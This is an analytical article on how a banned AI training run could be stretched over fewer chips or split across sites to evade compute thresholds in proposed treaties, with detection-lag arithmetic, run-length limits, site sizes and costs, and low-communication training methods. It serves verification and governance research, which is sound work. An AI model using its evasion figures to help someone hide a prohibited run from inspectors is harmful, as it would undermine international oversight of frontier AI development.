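# Stretching or splitting a prohibited AI training run to stay below detection thresholds

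## Compute thresholds, chip-time and detection lag

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The training program repeatedly feeds data through the model, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers usually do one long run on a large, broad dataset (pre-training), then shorter runs that adapt the model to particular uses (post-training).

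The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Several groups want governments to limit the size of training runs by international agreement, mostly because they fear that far more capable systems would escape human control. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI to be lethal if anyone builds it soon. The draft would limit computation rather than capability, on the grounds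 that nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, whereas operations are fairly easy to define and count, and recent advances have come mainly from using more of them. The chips are also expensive and made by very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

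MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification calls compute a "useful, though imperfect" proxy. It is imperfect mainly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, so a fixed limit permits a more capable model every year. Their draft therefore also restricts research on training methods.

No agreement of this kind is in force, and as of late November 2026 none appears close. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments by six American companies. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply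 chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) adds that an American–Chinese mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet operational. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement includes this agreement, and that Trump has declared himself against "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The limits on training below are proposals, apart from two domestic or regional laws.

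### Total and rate thresholds

A total threshold limits the FLOP used to train a model. A rate threshold sets the size above which the owner of a cluster, a group of chips that can work together, must register it or may not have it at all. Drafters can state a rate threshold in FLOP/s, chips or memory. Because chips differ, they often count in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

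Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found numerical limits in four: the MIRI draft, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table compares these with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Conversions from FLOP/s to H100-equivalents are simple division.

| Proposal or law | Total: ban above | Total: duties above | Rate: ban above | Rate: duties above |
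|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000) |
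| EU AI Act | none | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| California SB 53 | none | 10²⁶ FLOP | none | none |

The EU AI Act and SB 53 use training compute to determine which developers have extra duties, and neither bans models above a given size. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. SB 53 requires safety disclosures from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning.

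The compute thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's is the strictest, and DeepSeek-V3's training run would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms, to leave a margin for better ones. Below the ban, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report a run beforehand, hand over its code and data for review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

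### The arithmetic of a run

Four quantities determine the size of a run:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Chip-time is the number of chips multiplied by how long they run. For a given chip and utilisation, it depends only on the total computation in the run.

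At half utilisation, one H100-equivalent delivers 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic needs about 23,400 chip-days, or 64 chip-years. Scher and colleagues arrive at half that because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast. By their calculation, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Their draft counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format used, whichever figure is higher, so each 8-bit operation counts in full. They call 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation "realistic but optimistic". Since the evader chooses the number format, it is safer for a verifier to assume the faster rate. The examples below do so, which gives about 11,700 chip-days for 10²⁴ FLOP.

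### Stretching and splitting

A training run just over the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP ban threshold would take 73 days on 160 H100-equivalents in one building. That cluster is ten times the size the draft allows without registration.

Stretching means doing the same run with fewer chips for longer. With 16 chips, a tenth as many, the run takes two years, which is ten times as long, so the total compute is unchanged. The cluster is now at the rate threshold and doesn't need to be registered, but the run still passes 10²⁴ FLOP and is still illegal. Given enough time, stretching can avoid any rate threshold, but it can't avoid a threshold on total compute.

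A threshold on total compute is not enough on its own, because a verifier outside the building can at best observe rates (power, heat, the number of chips delivered). Working out the total also requires knowing how long the chips ran and what they were doing. Scher and colleagues chose their cluster limit as a complement for this reason. If unregistered hardware is slow enough, an illegally large run on it takes too long to be practical.

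Dividing the limit on total compute by the limit on compute rate gives the shortest run that can break the first while respecting the second, provided the evader uses a single cluster. A cluster exactly at the rate ban in *A Narrow Path*, running at full peak speed, would need 10⁸ seconds, or 3.2 years, to reach the proposal's total ban of 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's numbers give 116 days. Real clusters run below peak speed, and at 50 per cent utilisation these times rise to more than six years and about 230 days.

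Splitting removes that proviso by dividing one run over several sites, intervals, accounts or providers. In the example, the evader puts 16 chips in each of ten towns to train one model together. If connecting the towns causes no loss of efficiency, which is a generous assumption, the run again takes 73 days, and an inspector at any one site finds a cluster too small to need registration. Renting chips under several customer names, each with a run below the reporting threshold, is also splitting.

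Scher and colleagues anticipated this in their draft, which defines a cluster to include chips that share a building, chips in separate machines joined by more than 25 gigabits per second, and any chips that someone networks "to perform workloads together". The draft also forbids breaking up a cluster to escape registration and rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Under these rules, the ten towns hold one unregistered cluster of 160 chips, and the run is still prohibited. But no single site reveals the violation, so someone has to connect the sites to detect it. MIRI notes that monitoring only the large data centres gives a cheater a reason to spread the run over many smaller ones.

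### Detection lag, confirmation and response

The detection lag is the time from the start of a violation to its confirmed detection. The first part lasts until something raises suspicion, such as a satellite image, an odd electricity bill or an informant. The second part is the confirmation time, in which the verifier rules out innocent explanations to a standard that other governments will accept. The response time begins after confirmation and lasts until somebody has stopped the run.

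The run duration is a separate quantity, and the evader sets it by choosing the number of chips. A 73-day run can have a detection lag of three weeks, or of three years if the evidence surfaces long after the model exists. Warning helps to stop the run only if

time to suspicion + confirmation time + response time < run duration

or, in shorter form, if detection lag plus response time is less than the run. Suppose, purely for illustration, that suspicion arises on day 30 and confirmation takes 20 days. The lag is 50 days, and the response has 23 days left in the 73-day run. If the same delays applied to the two-year run, about 680 days would remain. Stretching hands the verifier time in this way, though the smaller site may also take much longer to arouse suspicion.

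Verifiers need to detect a prohibited run before it ends. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a dangerous model, controls on training are no longer enough and governments must also control its use, which is far more intrusive. Under a rate threshold, the violation begins when the evader assembles an unregistered cluster, so verifiers may have the weeks of preparation, as well as the run itself, to detect it.

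Each term in the inequality depends on where the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accounting for the use of known data centres from making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. At a known site, the lag can be very short. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports experiments that used a power meter outside the chips to detect training disguised as inference, the everyday running of a finished model. Over a long run, the test caught most of the disguised training within a day. The best disguise went undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more compute, and so nearly twice the chip-time, to reach the same result. Response at a known site can also be quick, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single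 point, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe.

The verifier has none of these advantages with chips whose location or owner it does not know. Confirmation may require a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council must approve these inspections. Its founding members are the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If the consensus rule covers inspections, a suspected member could delay a visit to its own site. The response begins with diplomacy and sanctions, which can easily take longer than a 73-day run.

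Arms control has faced the same calculation before. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty treated collecting information, judging its significance and having countermeasures in time as distinct tasks. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, sets its timeliness goals so that detection time roughly matches the time a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. For a training run, the equivalent of that conversion time is the run's duration. Copying the rule literally would be a mistake, because a detection lag equal to the run leaves no time to respond.

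A fixed detection standard can also become outdated. Gan models two countries that pause AI development while one of them secretly continues, and asks how long the cheater needs to catch up with the paused leader. His deadline is this catch-up time rather than the length of a single run, but the same logic applies, since detection and response together must take less time than catching up. Because both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. If a violation began in month 12 and a verifier found it ten months later, the verifier would have met a one-year detection standard but still been too late. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts, but the mechanism is robust because more hidden chips can complete the same FLOP in less time.

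Monitoring may deter a country from starting a prohibited run even if it would usually detect the run too late to stop it. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of a finding within the 12-month window is enough to make cheating no better than compliance, even though the average wait for a finding is about 31 months. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. A verifier that wants to stop runs as well as deter them needs a much shorter detection lag.

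## Running fewer chips for longer

If an evader uses fewer chips at a site, its power draw falls and the run lengthens in proportion. The table gives both for three training totals: 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban in the MIRI draft begins; 10²⁵, the threshold for Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban and for the EU's extra duties; and 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 53. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, at which one H100-equivalent performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.

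| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | 10²⁴ FLOP (29,000 chip-days) | 10²⁵ FLOP (290,000 chip-days) | 10²⁶ FLOP (2.9 million chip-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 kW | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The power column assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about 10 MW for 10,000 of them. Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. The research institute Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents and the power of the largest sites at just under a gigawatt. That is less than 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent, so an evader with the latest chips would draw perhaps a third less power than the table shows.

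Running fewer chips for longer does not save energy. At 1 kW per chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 0.7 GWh whether 10,000 chips do it in three days or 100 chips do it in 292 days. Only the power draw changes, from 10 MW to 100 kW. How much a verifier can detect at each level is a separate question.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic roughly halves the chip-time, to about 14,600 chip-days for 10²⁴ FLOP. With 50 per cent utilisation as well, the figure falls to 11,700 chip-days, the evader's best case, so every duration in the table could be 2.5 times shorter. The chip-time saved by 8-bit arithmetic depends on the hardware. Rahman's MIRI study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), lists Nvidia's H100 and GH200 and one version of Google's TPU as having fast 8-bit arithmetic, but includes Nvidia's older A100 and Huawei's Ascend chips only in its 16-bit list. A verifier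 who knows what kind of chips are missing can therefore narrow the estimate.

### The limit on run length

By the table's figures, an evader with 100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 80 years. Nobody would start such a run, because someone who waited a few years and bought better chips would finish sooner. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* made this argument about scientific computing before large AI models existed. Assuming that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, it showed that a group with a large enough calculation gets more done if it delays buying its computer.

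Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a limit on AI training. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T. If it starts at time S, the run lasts L = T − S. The chips on sale at time S perform H₀ × e^(gS) operations per dollar in each unit of time, where H₀ is today's figure and g is the rate of improvement. By the deadline, each dollar has bought

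H₀ × e^(gS) × L = H₀ × e^(gT) × L × e^(−gL)

The part H₀ × e^(gT) is the same however long the run is, so the developer wants to maximise L × e^(−gL). A longer run gains from the factor L, because the chips work for more time, and loses from the factor e^(−gL), because the chips are older. The slope of this expression is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when

L = 1/g

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Something that improves threefold every year has g = ln 3, or about 1.1, which gives a limit of 0.91 years. If chips and training methods improve while budgets grow, their growth rates add and the limit gets shorter.

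A run half as long as the limit of 1/g gets 82 per cent of the best result, a run twice as long as the limit gets 74 per cent, and a run three times as long gets 41 per cent. An evader with another reason to go slowly can therefore exceed the limit by a good margin before the loss becomes serious.

Using 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the longest worthwhile training run would last 3.6 years if only chips improved, 1.2 years if software improved too, and 6.5 months if budgets also grew. They assumed that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents chips does best to wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent a very large number of them briefly, rather than stretch the run.

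The evidence that developers behave this way is weak. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the model with past runs and found that their lengths fitted all the model's bounds except the shortest, but that the data did not support the model's account of how researchers choose a length. The limit is better understood as the point beyond which extending a run becomes wasteful than as a prediction of what an evader will do.

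### Growth rates with and without a treaty

For the unregulated present, Rahman assumes that each year chip performance per dollar grows 1.37-fold, software efficiency threefold and spending on the largest training runs 3.5-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates add up to 0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25 = 2.67, which gives a limit of 1/2.67 years, or about 4.5 months. Under the MIRI draft, he assumes annual growth of 6 per cent in hardware, 50 per cent in software and 3 per cent in investment, based on correspondence with Scher and colleagues. The sum is then 0.49 and the limit is 740 days.

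*Trends in AI* supports his figures for the present. It has the same 3.5-fold growth in training costs and a slightly faster rate for chips, 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which shortens the limit only from 4.5 to 4.4 months.

Whether rising budgets belong in the sum is less clear. Epoch AI left them out when it updated the limit, because a developer can probably start a run now and add chips as it buys them. This gave a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a more careful version to their article, in which the developer adds chips as money arrives but keeps the training recipe it chose at the start. At current growth rates, the limit in that version is about six months. The limit today is therefore somewhere between four and nine months, depending on how one treats budgets. The largest developers are already close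 to it. Epoch AI finds that their training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach nine months around 2027.

The treaty figure is much less certain, because no treaty exists and the growth rates are assumptions. Software accounts for more than four-fifths of the total growth rate in Rahman's treaty case, so his 740 days depend mainly on how effective the research restrictions are. The next table shows how the limit changes with that assumption. The last column gives the smallest single site that can complete 10²⁵ FLOP within the limit, at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

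| Case | Hardware, yearly growth | Software | Investment | Limit | Smallest site for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, recent rates | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months | 2,100 chips |
| Epoch AI's rates, November 2026 | 1.49× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.4 months | 2,200 chips |
| The same, without rising budgets | 1.49× | 3× | not counted | 8 months | 1,200 chips |
| Rahman, under a treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 740 days | 400 chips |
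| Treaty, but software progress continues | 1.06× | 3× | 1.03× | 308 days | 950 chips |
| Treaty, and software progress stops | 1.06× | none | 1.03× | 11 years | 70 chips |

Scher and colleagues want to stop progress in algorithms altogether. If they succeeded, an evader would lose almost every economic reason to hurry. Rahman thinks a partial reduction is more realistic.

### The smallest site that finishes in time

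Dividing a run's total chip-time by the limit on its length gives the smallest site an evader can sensibly use. The costs below cover only hardware. They assume about $50,000 per chip, based on Rahman's price of $25,000 for an H100 and his multipliers for the server and the rest of the cluster.

| Total | Finishing in 4.5 months | Finishing in 740 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 210 chips, 210 kW, $11 million | 40 chips, 40 kW, $2 million |
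| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,100 chips, 2.1 MW, $110 million | 400 chips, 400 kW, $20 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 21,000 chips, 21 MW, $1.1 billion | 4,000 chips, 4 MW, $200 million |

An evader therefore loses less by training slowly when a treaty slows the whole field. In Rahman's treaty case, the smallest sensible site is about a fifth of its present size, and its power draw and hardware cost shrink in proportion. An evader training in 8-bit arithmetic would need about half as many chips as the table shows.

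There are still reasons for a treaty to restrict research. If software kept improving threefold a year, a run just under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be as effective at the end of those 740 days as a run about nine times larger is today. Slower research also means that an evader who uses the longer limit trains for two years instead of a few months. Using fewer chips makes the run less visible, so whether the extra time makes detection more likely overall depends on the detection rate at each cluster size.

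### An evader with a fixed stock of chips

Rahman's calculation assumes an evader who could wait and buy better chips with a bigger budget, which may not be possible under a working agreement. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a covert project has only the chips it kept hidden when the agreement began. It then gains only better software by waiting, so g falls to the rate of software progress alone.

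If software improves by 50 per cent a year under a treaty, as Rahman assumes, the sensible run for an evader with a fixed stock of chips lasts 1/ln 1.5 years, or about 2.5 years. A verifier who treated 740 days as the longest plausible duration would underestimate that run by about five months. At today's threefold annual rate of improvement, the sensible run lasts 11 months, compared with 4.4 months for an evader who can buy more chips. In both cases, having a fixed stock lengthens the sensible run.

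Software progress is also the hardest of the three rates to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. Their agreement is a little less reassuring than it looks because the methods differ. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), derived its threefold figure from the falling price of running open models on benchmarks, which is only indirect evidence about training.

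Other estimates lie far outside that range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the smallest training run so far to reach each level of capability, and its 60-fold figure comes from one subjective weighting of those levels.

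| Software progress per year | Limit for a fixed stock | Hidden chips needed for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Rahman's treaty case) | 900 days | 320 |
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 780 days | 380 |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 330 days | 880 |
| 10× (high end for Epoch AI) | 160 days | 1,800 |
| 60× (MIRI) | 90 days | 3,300 |

The low estimates are probably more relevant to an isolated project. Epoch AI suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and Gundlach's figure excludes such gains. A covert team that cannot easily obtain new data, or that works while most research elsewhere has stopped, would see slow progress, so it could reasonably plan a run of two years or more.

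The formula also assumes that the team cannot improve its methods once training has begun. The more it can improve them during the run, the less it gains by waiting to start, and the longer the limit becomes. For these reasons the formula does not give a verifier a firm upper bound on how long an evader with a fixed stock of chips would keep training. It does show that such an evader has no economic reason to rush, and has good reason to use all its chips unless a smaller site would be harder to find.

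### Durations implied by the proposed thresholds

A pair of total and rate thresholds sets a minimum run length, which will deter an evader only if it is long compared with the limits above. The middle column of the table assumes 16-bit arithmetic at full peak speed. No real 16-bit run reaches that speed, but 8-bit training on an H100 matches it at 50 per cent utilisation, which is the best case for the evader.

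| Proposal and pair of thresholds | At 16-bit peak speed | 16-bit at 40 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, post-training ban: 10²³ FLOP at 16 H100-equivalents | 73 days | 183 days |
| MIRI draft, general ban: 10²⁴ FLOP at 16 H100-equivalents | 2 years | 5 years |
| *A Narrow Path*: 10²⁷ FLOP at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*: 10²⁷ FLOP at 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 116 days | 289 days |

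Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan, the EU AI Act and SB 53 have no rate threshold, so they imply no minimum duration.

Under the general ban in the MIRI draft, an evader with 16 chips would need at least 731 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, just within Rahman's limit of 740 days under a treaty. Scher and colleagues call a run of this length "somewhat impractical". That is fair at today's pace of progress, but less convincing in the slower world their agreement is meant to create, where the best length for a run is about two years. They consider lowering the cluster limit to 8 H100-equivalents if necessary. The run would then take four years, but effective compute per dollar falls slowly beyond the best length, so it would still get about three-quarters as much per dollar as the two-year run.

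The shortest duration in the draft, 73 days for post-training, may matter more than the others. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have openly released the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them. An evader could improve on one of these models with further training, whereas a new run of 10²⁴ FLOP would at best produce a model of the same class. The draft bans such further training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the general limit, but it keeps the cluster limit at 16 chips. A single small cluster can therefore cross this threshold in two and a half to six months, well inside the 740-day limit under a treaty.

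*A Narrow Path* implies the longest wait, and the value of its rate threshold depends heavily on whether AI progress slows. If progress continued at today's pace and the limit were eight months, a run of 3.2 years would get only about 11 per cent of the best result per dollar. Under a treaty, with a limit of 740 days, it would get 89 per cent. The evader's efficiency also matters a great deal here, because at 40 per cent utilisation the run would take 7.9 years and the treaty figure would drop to 21 per cent. Aguirre's rate and total thresholds in *Keep the Future Human* do little to discourage a patient evader, with or without a slowdown, since a cluster just below his rate threshold can reach the banned total in less than ten months at an ordinary utilisation.

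### Obsolescence, failures and rivals

A model trained in a long run reflects the methods available when the run started. In Rahman's treaty case, software improves 2.3-fold over 740 days, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP delivers what a run of about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would with up-to-date methods. Outside a treaty, the model would fall much further behind, because competitors could also use more compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, or 26-fold over 740 days, before counting software gains. Under a treaty, obsolescence does less to discourage stretching, because lawful developers must stay below 10²⁴ FLOP. Even after the discount for outdated methods, the evader's model would have more than four times the effective compute of the largest legal one.

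Frequent hardware failures are mostly a problem of cluster size, though they are often given as a reason to keep runs short. Sevilla and colleagues list them among the factors that shorten the optimal run, citing the logbook of OPT, an earlier Meta model, whose engineers could not train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 servers. Rahman notes that Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. If that rate holds, the expected number of failures depends on chip-time, which stretching does not change. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 14 failures, one every two days on 1,000 chips or one every seven weeks on 40 chips.

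Duration matters if the evader cannot replace failed chips. At Meta's failure rate, each chip has about a 6 per cent chance of failing in a 4.5-month run and a 30 per cent chance in a 740-day run. Many failures are probably repairable, so the share of chips lost permanently would be smaller. Still, a covert project under chip tracking would have to start with spares, slow down towards the end or risk buying replacements on a market that inspectors watch.

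A rival who starts later on faster chips can also finish first. *Simulations* (2012) considers a group that starts a long calculation at once while a competitor waits for a faster computer. If the calculation takes τ years on today's machines and computing speed grows at rate g, a competitor who waits t years finishes after t + τ × e^(−gt) years. When τ is below 1/g, waiting only makes the competitor finish later, so the group that starts first wins. With the version of Moore's law in *Simulations*, 1/g is 2.17 years. It is coincidentally almost the same in Rahman's treaty case, where hardware and software improve but budgets are equal.

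An evader with 100 chips would need eight years for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under those treaty rates, a rival with the same budget could wait 2.8 years, buy newer chips, use newer methods and reach the same result about three years before the evader. With 400 chips, the run would take two years, and a rival with the same budget could not finish sooner by waiting. *Simulations* calls its assumption that the first group never upgrades its computer "somewhat unrealistic", but it is quite realistic for an evader who cannot buy new chips.

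The rival in this calculation must be another evader or a developer in a country that has left the agreement, because the treaty forbids everyone else from doing the run. An evader who stretches a run over two years is therefore also betting that the agreement will last. If it collapsed after one year, a developer with 10,000 chips could start then and finish the same 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, while the evader's 400 chips would need another year.

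## Splitting a run across many sites

An evader who takes two years over a run of 10²⁵ FLOP still needs 200 to 400 chips, depending on the number format. If the evader spread them over a dozen or two buildings, each group could stay under the MIRI draft's limit of 16. The draft forbids this, but MIRI also counted on slow internet links to make it impractical. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), developers considered ordinary links far too slow for the amount of data that chips exchange during a training run.

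### Why developers trained in one place

In the usual method, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. In each step, each group calculates a small change to every parameter. The groups then average their changes and apply the average to all the copies, so they start the next step with identical models. Because the groups exchange a change for every parameter, each exchange is about as large as the model.

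Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, one exchange of updates between sites would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 training steps, so with one exchange per step, the run would last some 5,000 years. Distance adds further delay, because each connection along the way takes time to load and unload the data. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil called training a frontier model over a network of ordinary computers almost impossible.

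Large companies can partly avoid the problem by laying or leasing fast fibre between their data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way. They call this distributed training, because one organisation coordinates several sites, and use decentralised training for projects in which independent contributors supply the chips. A secret run would have one organisation in charge, so it would count as distributed, but most of the public evidence about training over ordinary internet connections comes from decentralised projects.

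### Exchanging updates less often

In low-communication training, the copies do not have to be identical after every step. In local SGD, which Sebastian Stich analysed in a 2019 paper, each site trains its own copy for a number of steps before the sites average their parameters. If they average every 100 steps instead of after every step, they send a hundredth of the data.

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced an improved version, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). At each exchange, every site sends the change in its parameters since the last exchange. The training program averages these changes into a single large step and combines it with the direction of earlier large steps. Epoch AI reports that the method worked with up to 500 local steps between exchanges, with only a small loss in quality.

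DiLoCo still sends its data in bursts, and the chips wait during each burst. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues. This spreads the traffic evenly and removes most of the waiting.

Both methods still required all sites to keep pace with each other, so one slow or broken site could hold up the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. The team tested the method on a model of 5 billion parameters while simulating the failures expected in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Eight separate groups of chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for ordinary training, and the two approaches'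 average scores on text tests were within half a point of each other.

The method matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion parameters. In a separate trial, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google wanted to keep large legal runs going when hardware fails, but the method also means that closing one site no longer stops a split run. The method can also combine chips of different generations. In one experiment, the slowest groups of chips ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the model was as good as one from a run in which every group waited for the others. A count of unaccounted-for chips therefore has to include older ones.

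Pre-training is the hardest phase to split. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, is easier. Many copies of the model attempt tasks, and the developer updates the model based on their scores. The copies can be a few updates out of date, so slow links between sites matter less. Epoch AI describes the start-up Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project, which used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. The MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is the easiest to cross with a single small cluster. Since the work divides well, several such clusters could cross it in weeks.

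### Public runs over the internet

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative pre-training run over the internet, though the company 0G Labs (2026) disputes this and claims a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Anyone could join, and a public blockchain coordinated and rewarded the contributors. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 at any one time.

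Each contributor trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. The program sent only the largest changes, rounded very coarsely, which reduced the data more than 146-fold. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024, each exchange took about 8 minutes, even though that model, with 10 billion parameters, was seven times smaller.

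Covenant-72B did about as well as two models of similar size trained in single data centres. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 80.6, against Llama 2's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison does not control for data or training methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it does not show that Covenant-72B is on a par with current frontier models.

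Covenant-72B shows that groups of chips close to the MIRI draft's cluster limit can train a fairly large model together over ordinary connections. The groups were not quite below the limit, because each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, and the draft allows 16. The run's total training compute was also only about half the draft's ban threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that the FLOP used in decentralised runs grew 600,000-fold after 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs overall grew fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, decentralised runs were about a thousand times smaller than the largest runs. They would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, the volunteer computing project Folding@home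 had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment, about $30 billion, could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

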